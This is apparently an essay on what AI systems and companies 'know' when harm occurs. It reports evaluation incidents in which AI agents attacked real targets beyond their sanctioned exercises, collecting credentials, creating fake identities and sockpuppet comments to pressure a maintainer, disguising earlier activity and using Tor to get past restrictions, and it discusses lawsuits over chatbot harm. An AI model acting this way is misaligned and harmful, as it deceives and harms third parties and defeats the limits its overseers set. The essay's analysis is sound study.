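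The 5.5% measures how often the model stopped, and the model could have recognised the company more often and continued anyway. But it always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, so in most of the other replays it probably never reached that conclusion. This inference is uncertain because inserted words may influence the model more than a conclusion it reaches itself.

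It is also unclear how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of runs would end within 120 actions (0.945^12 ≈ 0.51), and only about 10% would still be going after 400. But if a model that has misread the company's name once tends to keep misreading it, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

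### The early version of Opus 4.6

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by accidentally giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

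The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines as part of the exercise. A model can therefore misjudge its target without believing that the internet it sees is fake. In answer to follow-up questions, this model likewise said that the machines were built for the exercise (79%) or belonged to a real third party taking part in it (21%), and it always said that it had authorisation.

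Those answers leave out part of the chain of thought. At action 904, the model wrote that the machines were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud computers. It raised this possibility only three times, all at about the same stage of the run. An investigator could say that the truth had occurred to the model, but not that it still believed this when it attacked. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others.

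### The software maintainer

The target was a person in the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical paper that shows how the attack began. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. Similar wording also led Opus 4.7 to the wrong target.

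Some of the agent's actions suggest that it thought the maintainer was a real person. It sent emails under invented names. After someone publicly warned that the code was malware, it planned to post a supportive comment from a second account a few minutes after its own reply, so that the comment would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These actions are good evidence that the agent had a model of a reader who could become suspicious and be reassured.

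However, a designer could build a security exercise in which the player has to fool a simulated maintainer, and the player would use the same tricks there. The deception therefore doesn't show whether the agent thought the maintainer was someone outside the test. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, doesn't show this either, because the agent used it to get past restrictions on GitHub. UK AISI called the evidence a "mixed picture" and said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

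The institute also found that in some runs a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. Such a belief gives a model reason to think it is expected to exceed them. But the agent also exceeded the limits in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

### The follow-up in October

Anthropic published its promised assessment of this incident on 23 October, the same day the institute published further findings. According to Infobae, the model's reasoning described the maintainers as part of the simulation but other users in the same conversation as real people. That distinction looks convenient, because the model needed the maintainers' approval. A more innocent explanation is that the model thought the project belonged to the exercise and naturally assumed that its maintainers did too, while anyone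 else who joined the discussion could have been an outsider.

The two organisations' results seem to conflict on whether telling the model the truth would have made it less likely to attack. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute explicitly told the model its target was a real person outside the evaluation, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that when asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often admitted that it would and continued. Yet in Anthropic's replays, the warning about real people mentioned in the previous section made the model much less likely to begin the attack.

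The timing and form of the warning may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its warning in the model's own notes before the attack began, and a model may trust its notes more than a message that could be part of the exercise. A warning that could have prevented the attack did little once the attack was under way. The model then stopped of its own accord in only 2% of Anthropic's replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

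A mistake about who the maintainer was may have helped start the attack, but it can't easily explain the whole attack, because correcting it partway through the replays rarely ended the attack. The model's admissions of harm also need careful wording in a report. They show what the model would say when asked about harm, but Punto Informatico reports that it almost never considered the possible harm unprompted.

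Newer models did better in these tests, but they may not be better at recognising real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If a newer model leaves the maintainer alone because it has noticed the test, its restraint isn't evidence that it believed the maintainer was real.

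## Whose knowledge counts when a deployed product causes harm, and when is ignorance no excuse?

A lawsuit over the paracetamol advice would name a company as the defendant, because a model can't pay damages or go to prison. The two sides would argue about what the company knew, when it knew it, and whether it should have known more, and the judge might never have to decide what the model believed. The relevant information can be split among a model, a filter and a safety team, so an investigator has to work out whose knowledge a finding describes.

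### A danger that the product flagged and the model missed

Suppose the chatbot's operator runs every message through a filter, which is a second, much smaller model that scores text for danger. In this invented example, the user asks for something to add to 4 g of paracetamol a day, and the following happens:

1. The filter gives the user's message a score of 0.72 for risk of overdose.
2. The product blocks messages only at 0.90 or above, so it lets this one through and writes the score to a log.
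3. The product puts together the model's context from the operator's instructions and the conversation, and leaves out the score.
4. The model recommends 1 g of acetaminophen four times a day.
5. The filter scores the reply without the user's message. The reply contains a normal adult dose, so it gets 0.04.
6. Overnight, a program adds the conversation to a list for the safety team. The list already has 3,000 unopened entries, and nobody gets to this one.

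There are at least four candidates for having known about the danger:

| Possible knower | What it had |
|---|---|
| The model in this conversation | The instructions, the user's message and whatever it had learned about the two drug names |
| The deployed system | All of that, plus the score of 0.72 and any stored memory of earlier chats |
| The company's staff | A list that they hadn't opened, and perhaps earlier complaints |
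| The company as a legal person | Whatever a court attributes to it |

One component recorded a sign of danger and another wrote the reply without it, so it would be misleading to say that the deployed system knew. A smoke detector wired to a light in a locked room can detect smoke, but few people would then say that the building knew about the fire. The investigator would do better to report that the filter scored the message at 0.72 and that the product didn't pass the score to the model.

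Conversely, the model might write "this makes 8 g" in its chain of thought while the filter scores the message at 0.05. The model would then have had information that no employee had, and if the operator deletes chains of thought, nobody may ever find out.

A company has no mind, so courts need rules for deciding which people's knowledge counts as the company's. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge had told the jury that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. English criminal courts have traditionally been more demanding, looking for a senior person who directed the company and had the required state of mind.

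Pooling what employees know and attributing it to the company raises the same problem as a model that has two facts and fails to combine them. One department may know that the chatbot treats drug names as separate products, and another that many users take paracetamol every day, without anybody realising that users will overdose. Pooling is easier to justify when the company had a duty to bring the facts together, as a bank does with its reports. It is harder to justify for fraud, because combining what several honest employees know doesn't make any of them dishonest. Courts have even less experience with scores that a machine recorded and no employee read.

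### Flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. None of their claims has been tested at trial.

Much of their case rests on the company's own records. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to Tech Policy Press, they say the company's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Fortune (2025) adds that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times.

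If these figures are right, part of the product repeatedly classified the conversations as dangerous. They don't show that the model received the scores while it was answering, or that any employee read them. The parents may not need to prove either. They can argue that a company fails to take reasonable care if it measures a danger as it develops but has no procedure for acting on the measurements.

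The parents also allege that the product missed a warning sign. Courthouse News reports their claim that the last image Raine sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT had months of earlier conversations that made its meaning clear. A filter that judges an image without the conversation around it could easily make this mistake. An investigator would need to establish whether the product recorded that score at the time or someone ran the image through the filter later, since the filter may have changed.

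OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' counts could be correct. OpenAI's figure may help its case on causation, but it is also some evidence that the model registered the danger, since the model was presumably responding to what he wrote. That inference would be weaker if single words triggered a standard message.

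Raine is now part of a much larger group of lawsuits, listed in a coordination order from the Superior Court of California (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July, lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the judge appointed a team to lead the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

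### What OpenAI's staff learned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June after its systems flagged it, but had not told the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that survivors and families allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, judged them a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations and policy side overruled them.

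OpenAI calls this description of its decision false and denies that public relations played any part. It says it concluded that the case fell short of its threshold for notifying the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

Unlike in Raine, the dispute here is about what people concluded after reading a user's messages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports a stronger allegation, that OpenAI knew the user was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. Reviewers in June 2025 could have known what she had written and believed she was dangerous. They could have known she was planning this attack only if she was already planning it and they had good evidence of it.

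OpenAI's lawyers rely on a similar distinction. Infobae reports their argument that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) describes their argument that the company doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's threats. California's legislature has limited that duty to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The lack of any mention of the school could matter a great deal if the court applied a similar rule to OpenAI, but it would matter much less if the question were only whether OpenAI should have recognised a risk to somebody.

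Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that between June 2025 and the attack she repeatedly discussed firearms with ChatGPT and had it describe fictional mass shootings. It also reports that the chatbot gave her practical help with a gun part. So the model may have had these messages in its context when no employee had read them, but lacked the warning signs that employees had seen on the first account. In April OpenAI wrote that a single message may seem harmless although a pattern "across conversations" suggests something more concerning (quoted in Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*). A product can detect such a pattern only if its developers built it to connect conversations.

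By late November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that one of them, from the government of British Columbia, claims that following the reviewers' advice could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also asked to move the cases to a court in British Columbia, and the judge set a hearing on that request for 17 December.

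### The records an investigator needs

Outsiders may struggle to get the evidence. According to Infobae, OpenAI asked the judge to keep the account's full history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. British Columbia and the school district replied that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts. Separately, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its practices and its dealings with the attacker, and that the company is challenging the order in court.

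For the paracetamol case, an investigator should ask the operator and the developer for at least these records:

- **The exact model version and its settings.** Tests and replays have to use the version that answered the user, which the developer may withdraw at any time. The parents of an epilepsy patient allege that GPT-4o coached her off her medication before she died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI withdrew that model from its consumer app the day after her death. The investigator should therefore ask the developer quickly to preserve the weights.
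- **The instructions.** These include the operator's text and the developer's general rules. In the epilepsy case, the parents point out that OpenAI's published rules treated refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit users couldn't override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less force. They use this as evidence that the company knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one here.
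- **Retrieved documents.** The investigator needs each search result or database entry as the model received it, because the page may have changed since. An outdated leaflet could explain the whole error.
- **Memory.** The stored history isn't enough. The product may have kept a note about paracetamol for months without adding it to the model's context that day, so the records must show which notes it added.
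- **Filter scores.** Each score should come with its time, the version of the filter, the threshold for action, and the name of every person or program that received it.
- **Earlier complaints and flags.** The investigator should find out who read each one, when, and what they decided.

A complaint gives a company notice of an allegation, but not knowledge that the allegation is true. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). After the hearing, OpenAI could still dispute her account, but it could no longer claim that it hadn't been told of the allegation.

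### Knowledge, recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness

Lawyers distinguish more states of mind than people do in everyday speech. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislators, defines the first three terms below. In the examples, a manager is deciding whether to release the health chatbot.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
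| Knowledge | Being aware that a fact is true, or that a result is practically certain | The manager has seen tests in which the chatbot regularly recommends double doses, and releases it to a million people. |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The manager has read of two double doses, realises that there may be more, and releases it anyway. |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that one should have noticed | The manager never thinks about drugs with two names. |
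| Wilful blindness | Believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation | The manager suspects the fault and cancels the test that would reveal it. |

For recklessness and criminal negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Someone suing for damages usually has to prove only a lack of ordinary care.

The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered mere indifference to a known risk. In the case, a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a deep fryer made by SEB, a French company. It had bought its sample outside the United States, so the fryer carried no American patent marking, and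 it then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent.

By that standard, the operator with 3,000 unread flags isn't wilfully blind just because its staff are slow, though it may well be negligent. It would come much closer to wilful blindness if a manager suspected that users were overdosing and ordered the staff to stop keeping the list.

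### Which facts does the defendant have to know?

A law that punishes someone who "knowingly" does something must make clear which facts the person has to know. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the defendant had given his employer false identity cards with numbers that belonged to real people. A federal law added two years in prison for anyone who "knowingly" used "a means of identification of another person" during certain crimes. He knew the numbers weren't his, but the government had no proof that he knew they belonged to someone else, and argued that it didn't need any. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because of how people normally use the word "knowingly". If we say someone knowingly ate a sandwich with cheese, we assume they knew it had cheese in it.

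Justice Samuel Alito added that context can change this. If a mugger knowingly assaulted two people in a park, one of whom worked for a certain company, nobody would assume the mugger knew where that victim worked. Judges therefore can't decide from grammar alone which facts a defendant has to know, and must also consider what the law is for.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it attacked was real but usually said that the company was part of the exercise. Suppose a law against "knowingly accessing a real company's computer without permission" applied to models. The evidence against the model would be strong if "knowingly" covered only the access and the fact that the company was real, but weak if it also covered the lack of permission. The investigator can't choose between these readings, but can report separately on each fact that the law might require the model to have known.

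The wording of a report about what someone knew also matters, because replacing one name with another for the same thing can make the report false. Legislators sometimes avoid the problem by making knowledge irrelevant. For example, a shop may be liable for selling alcohol to a child however old the child looked.

### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v. B2C2

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused its software to buy ether on behalf of two customers at roughly 250 times the market price. The seller was a program run by the trading firm B2C2. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had set it to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each if the exchange had too few orders to show a market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 either knew this or should have known. But no human at either firm was aware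 of the trades as they happened.

A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so the judges thought they could trace the output back to the person who had arranged for it. They asked whether Boonen had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of the mistake. Actual knowledge is what the person knew, including what the court called "Nelsonian knowledge", or shutting one's eyes to the obvious. Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in the same position would have known.

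Boonen had neither. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and partly to keep his program running. He could have predicted these trades only by foreseeing a long chain of failures. The morning after, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email showed only what he thought after seeing the trades, and that his surprise was evidence against his having planned to exploit them.

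One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any human trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Because the parties could still undo the trades without harming anyone else, he would have let Quoine cancel them. The majority objected to a similar argument from Quoine because the parties had chosen to trade without a human looking at each contract. An operator who lets a chatbot answer without a pharmacist has made a comparable choice, but the user who takes the pills may not realise that no pharmacist was involved.

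The majority's method works poorly for a language model because nobody typed in the advice to take acetaminophen the way Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts deterministic algorithms, which apply pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions, with systems whose outputs can vary. But variation is only part of the difficulty. Engineers can turn off a language model's randomness and get a repeatable answer, but no one will have decided what that answer should be. It comes from weights set during training, and from instructions and documents that other people may have supplied. The trial judge in Quoine foresaw that the law might need to develop for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

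Two parts of the judgment remain useful. The majority accepted that knowing the type of mistake could be enough, even if the programmer didn't foresee every detail. They also counted anything the programmer learned after writing the program but before the contract was made. By analogy, if the health chatbot's operator received complaints about doubled doses in March and left the product unchanged, its ignorance in January would not excuse an overdose in May.

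### A false statement that nobody at OpenAI had written

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) tested how far general awareness of a fault counts as knowledge. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

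A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, as the reader in this case had, would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, and that Walters had suffered no damage. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault, because Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and because treating the model's capacity for error as fault would have made OpenAI liable for every error. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's staff knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, but that didn't mean they knew it had made this statement or that the statement was false.

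Other courts don't have to follow this decision, and its reasoning depends on the facts of the case. A general warning about errors may protect a company less after someone reports a specific one. If Walters had written to OpenAI about the accusation and ChatGPT had kept repeating it, he could have argued that the company knew about the error.

### Judging AI without asking what it intended

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that AI systems could cause harm for which no person is liable. One reason is that many legal rules require somebody to have had a certain state of mind, and when a system acts with little human control, there may be nobody who had it. The Commission mentioned giving some AI systems legal personality as a radical possibility but did not recommend it. Even if a system could be sued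 in its own name, a court would still need a rule for deciding what it knew.

In 2024 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed to avoid that question. They regard AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions and work on behalf of people and companies. In their view, using a program in place of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care. Courts should therefore judge the program's conduct by objective standards, for example by asking whether it was reasonable, or by presuming that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would bear the responsibility.

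This would make the paracetamol case much simpler. A court would ask whether a competent adviser who received the same message would have noticed the overlap. A pharmacist would be expected to notice it, so the advice fell short, and nobody needs to interpret the model's activations to show that. Courts similarly hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, however sincerely the learner believed that the road was clear.

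One reason to resist the proposal as a general rule is that some wrongs consist largely of a state of mind. Suppose two chatbots tell a customer that a medicine is safe with alcohol. One relied on an outdated leaflet, while the other wrote in its chain of thought that the claim is false but will secure the sale. An objective standard of care treats both as the same failure, although the second looks far more like fraud. Presuming an intention wouldn't solve this, because a court might then treat the honest mistake as fraud too.

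It is also unclear whose competence should set the standard. A model may recall thousands of drug interactions that a pharmacist would have to look up, yet miss one that no pharmacist would miss. If courts compare the model with a good pharmacist, developers may be liable for errors that none of them can yet prevent, a result the judge in Walters wanted to avoid. Comparing it with other models could let every developer escape liability for a fault that all models share.

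Critics might add that companies would have less reason to keep chains of thought if courts did not use them. But a company that expects its model's reasoning to appear in court may also prefer not to store it.

Objective standards seem best suited to deciding whether the user deserves compensation, which is the question in most lawsuits over bad advice. They are less suitable for deciding whether someone committed fraud, and an engineer can't use them to decide whether to correct a false belief or stop the model disregarding a true one. Even under Ayres and Balkin's approach, an investigator has to establish what the user, the memory and the retrieved documents supplied before a court can decide what a competent adviser would have noticed.

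### Clifford's shipowner

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, trusts that Providence will protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, but it sinks and he collects the insurance money.

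Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity was no defence because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The shipowner is hard to place among the legal states of mind. He didn't know the ship would sink. He doesn't clearly meet the test for wilful blindness either, because by the time it sailed he no longer thought it was probably unsafe. The Model Penal Code likewise doesn't treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge if the person actually believes the opposite. He may not even have been reckless then, since he wasn't conscious of a risk. A prosecutor could argue that he was reckless earlier, when he still had doubts and decided against the overhaul, or negligent throughout. If only his state of mind on the day of departure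 counted, he would benefit from having deceived himself.

Clifford's shipowner can be blamed for how he arrived at his belief, because he controlled whether to order an inspection and which thoughts to dwell on. This modified version of Clifford's judgement holds even if, as some philosophers argue, nobody can choose what to believe and so nobody can deserve blame for a belief.

Claude Mythos 5 resembles the shipowner in some ways, since its reasoning raised an early concern that its target was real and then explained that concern away. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" would suit him too. So it makes sense to criticise the model's conclusion as badly supported, if one accepts talk of its beliefs at all.

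Blame usually involves more than that. We blame the shipowner because he could understand what he owed the passengers, he put his own money first, and we can demand that he answer for it. A model probably has no interests of its own to put first. It can apologise, but the apology, like Opus 4.7's concessions about permission, may reflect little more than the pressure of the question. The next copy of the model would not remember apologising. Developers can retrain a model that reasons badly without first deciding whether it deserves blame. Someone who thinks that models have beliefs and goals in the full sense might still want to blame them, but would have to explain what blame adds to retraining.

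Clifford's story applies more directly to the people who build and deploy models. They can order an inspection, they may save money by skipping it, and other people bear much of the risk. An investigator can look through their emails and test plans to find out whether anyone raised a doubt, what a check would have cost, and who decided against it.

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular noticed that the models could reach the internet. If so, their failure looks more like negligence than like the shipowner's self-deception, because no one had a doubt to suppress. Anthropic's account, published in July 2026, now serves as a warning to other developers. A developer that reads it and runs the same kind of exercise without checking for internet access could more easily be called reckless.
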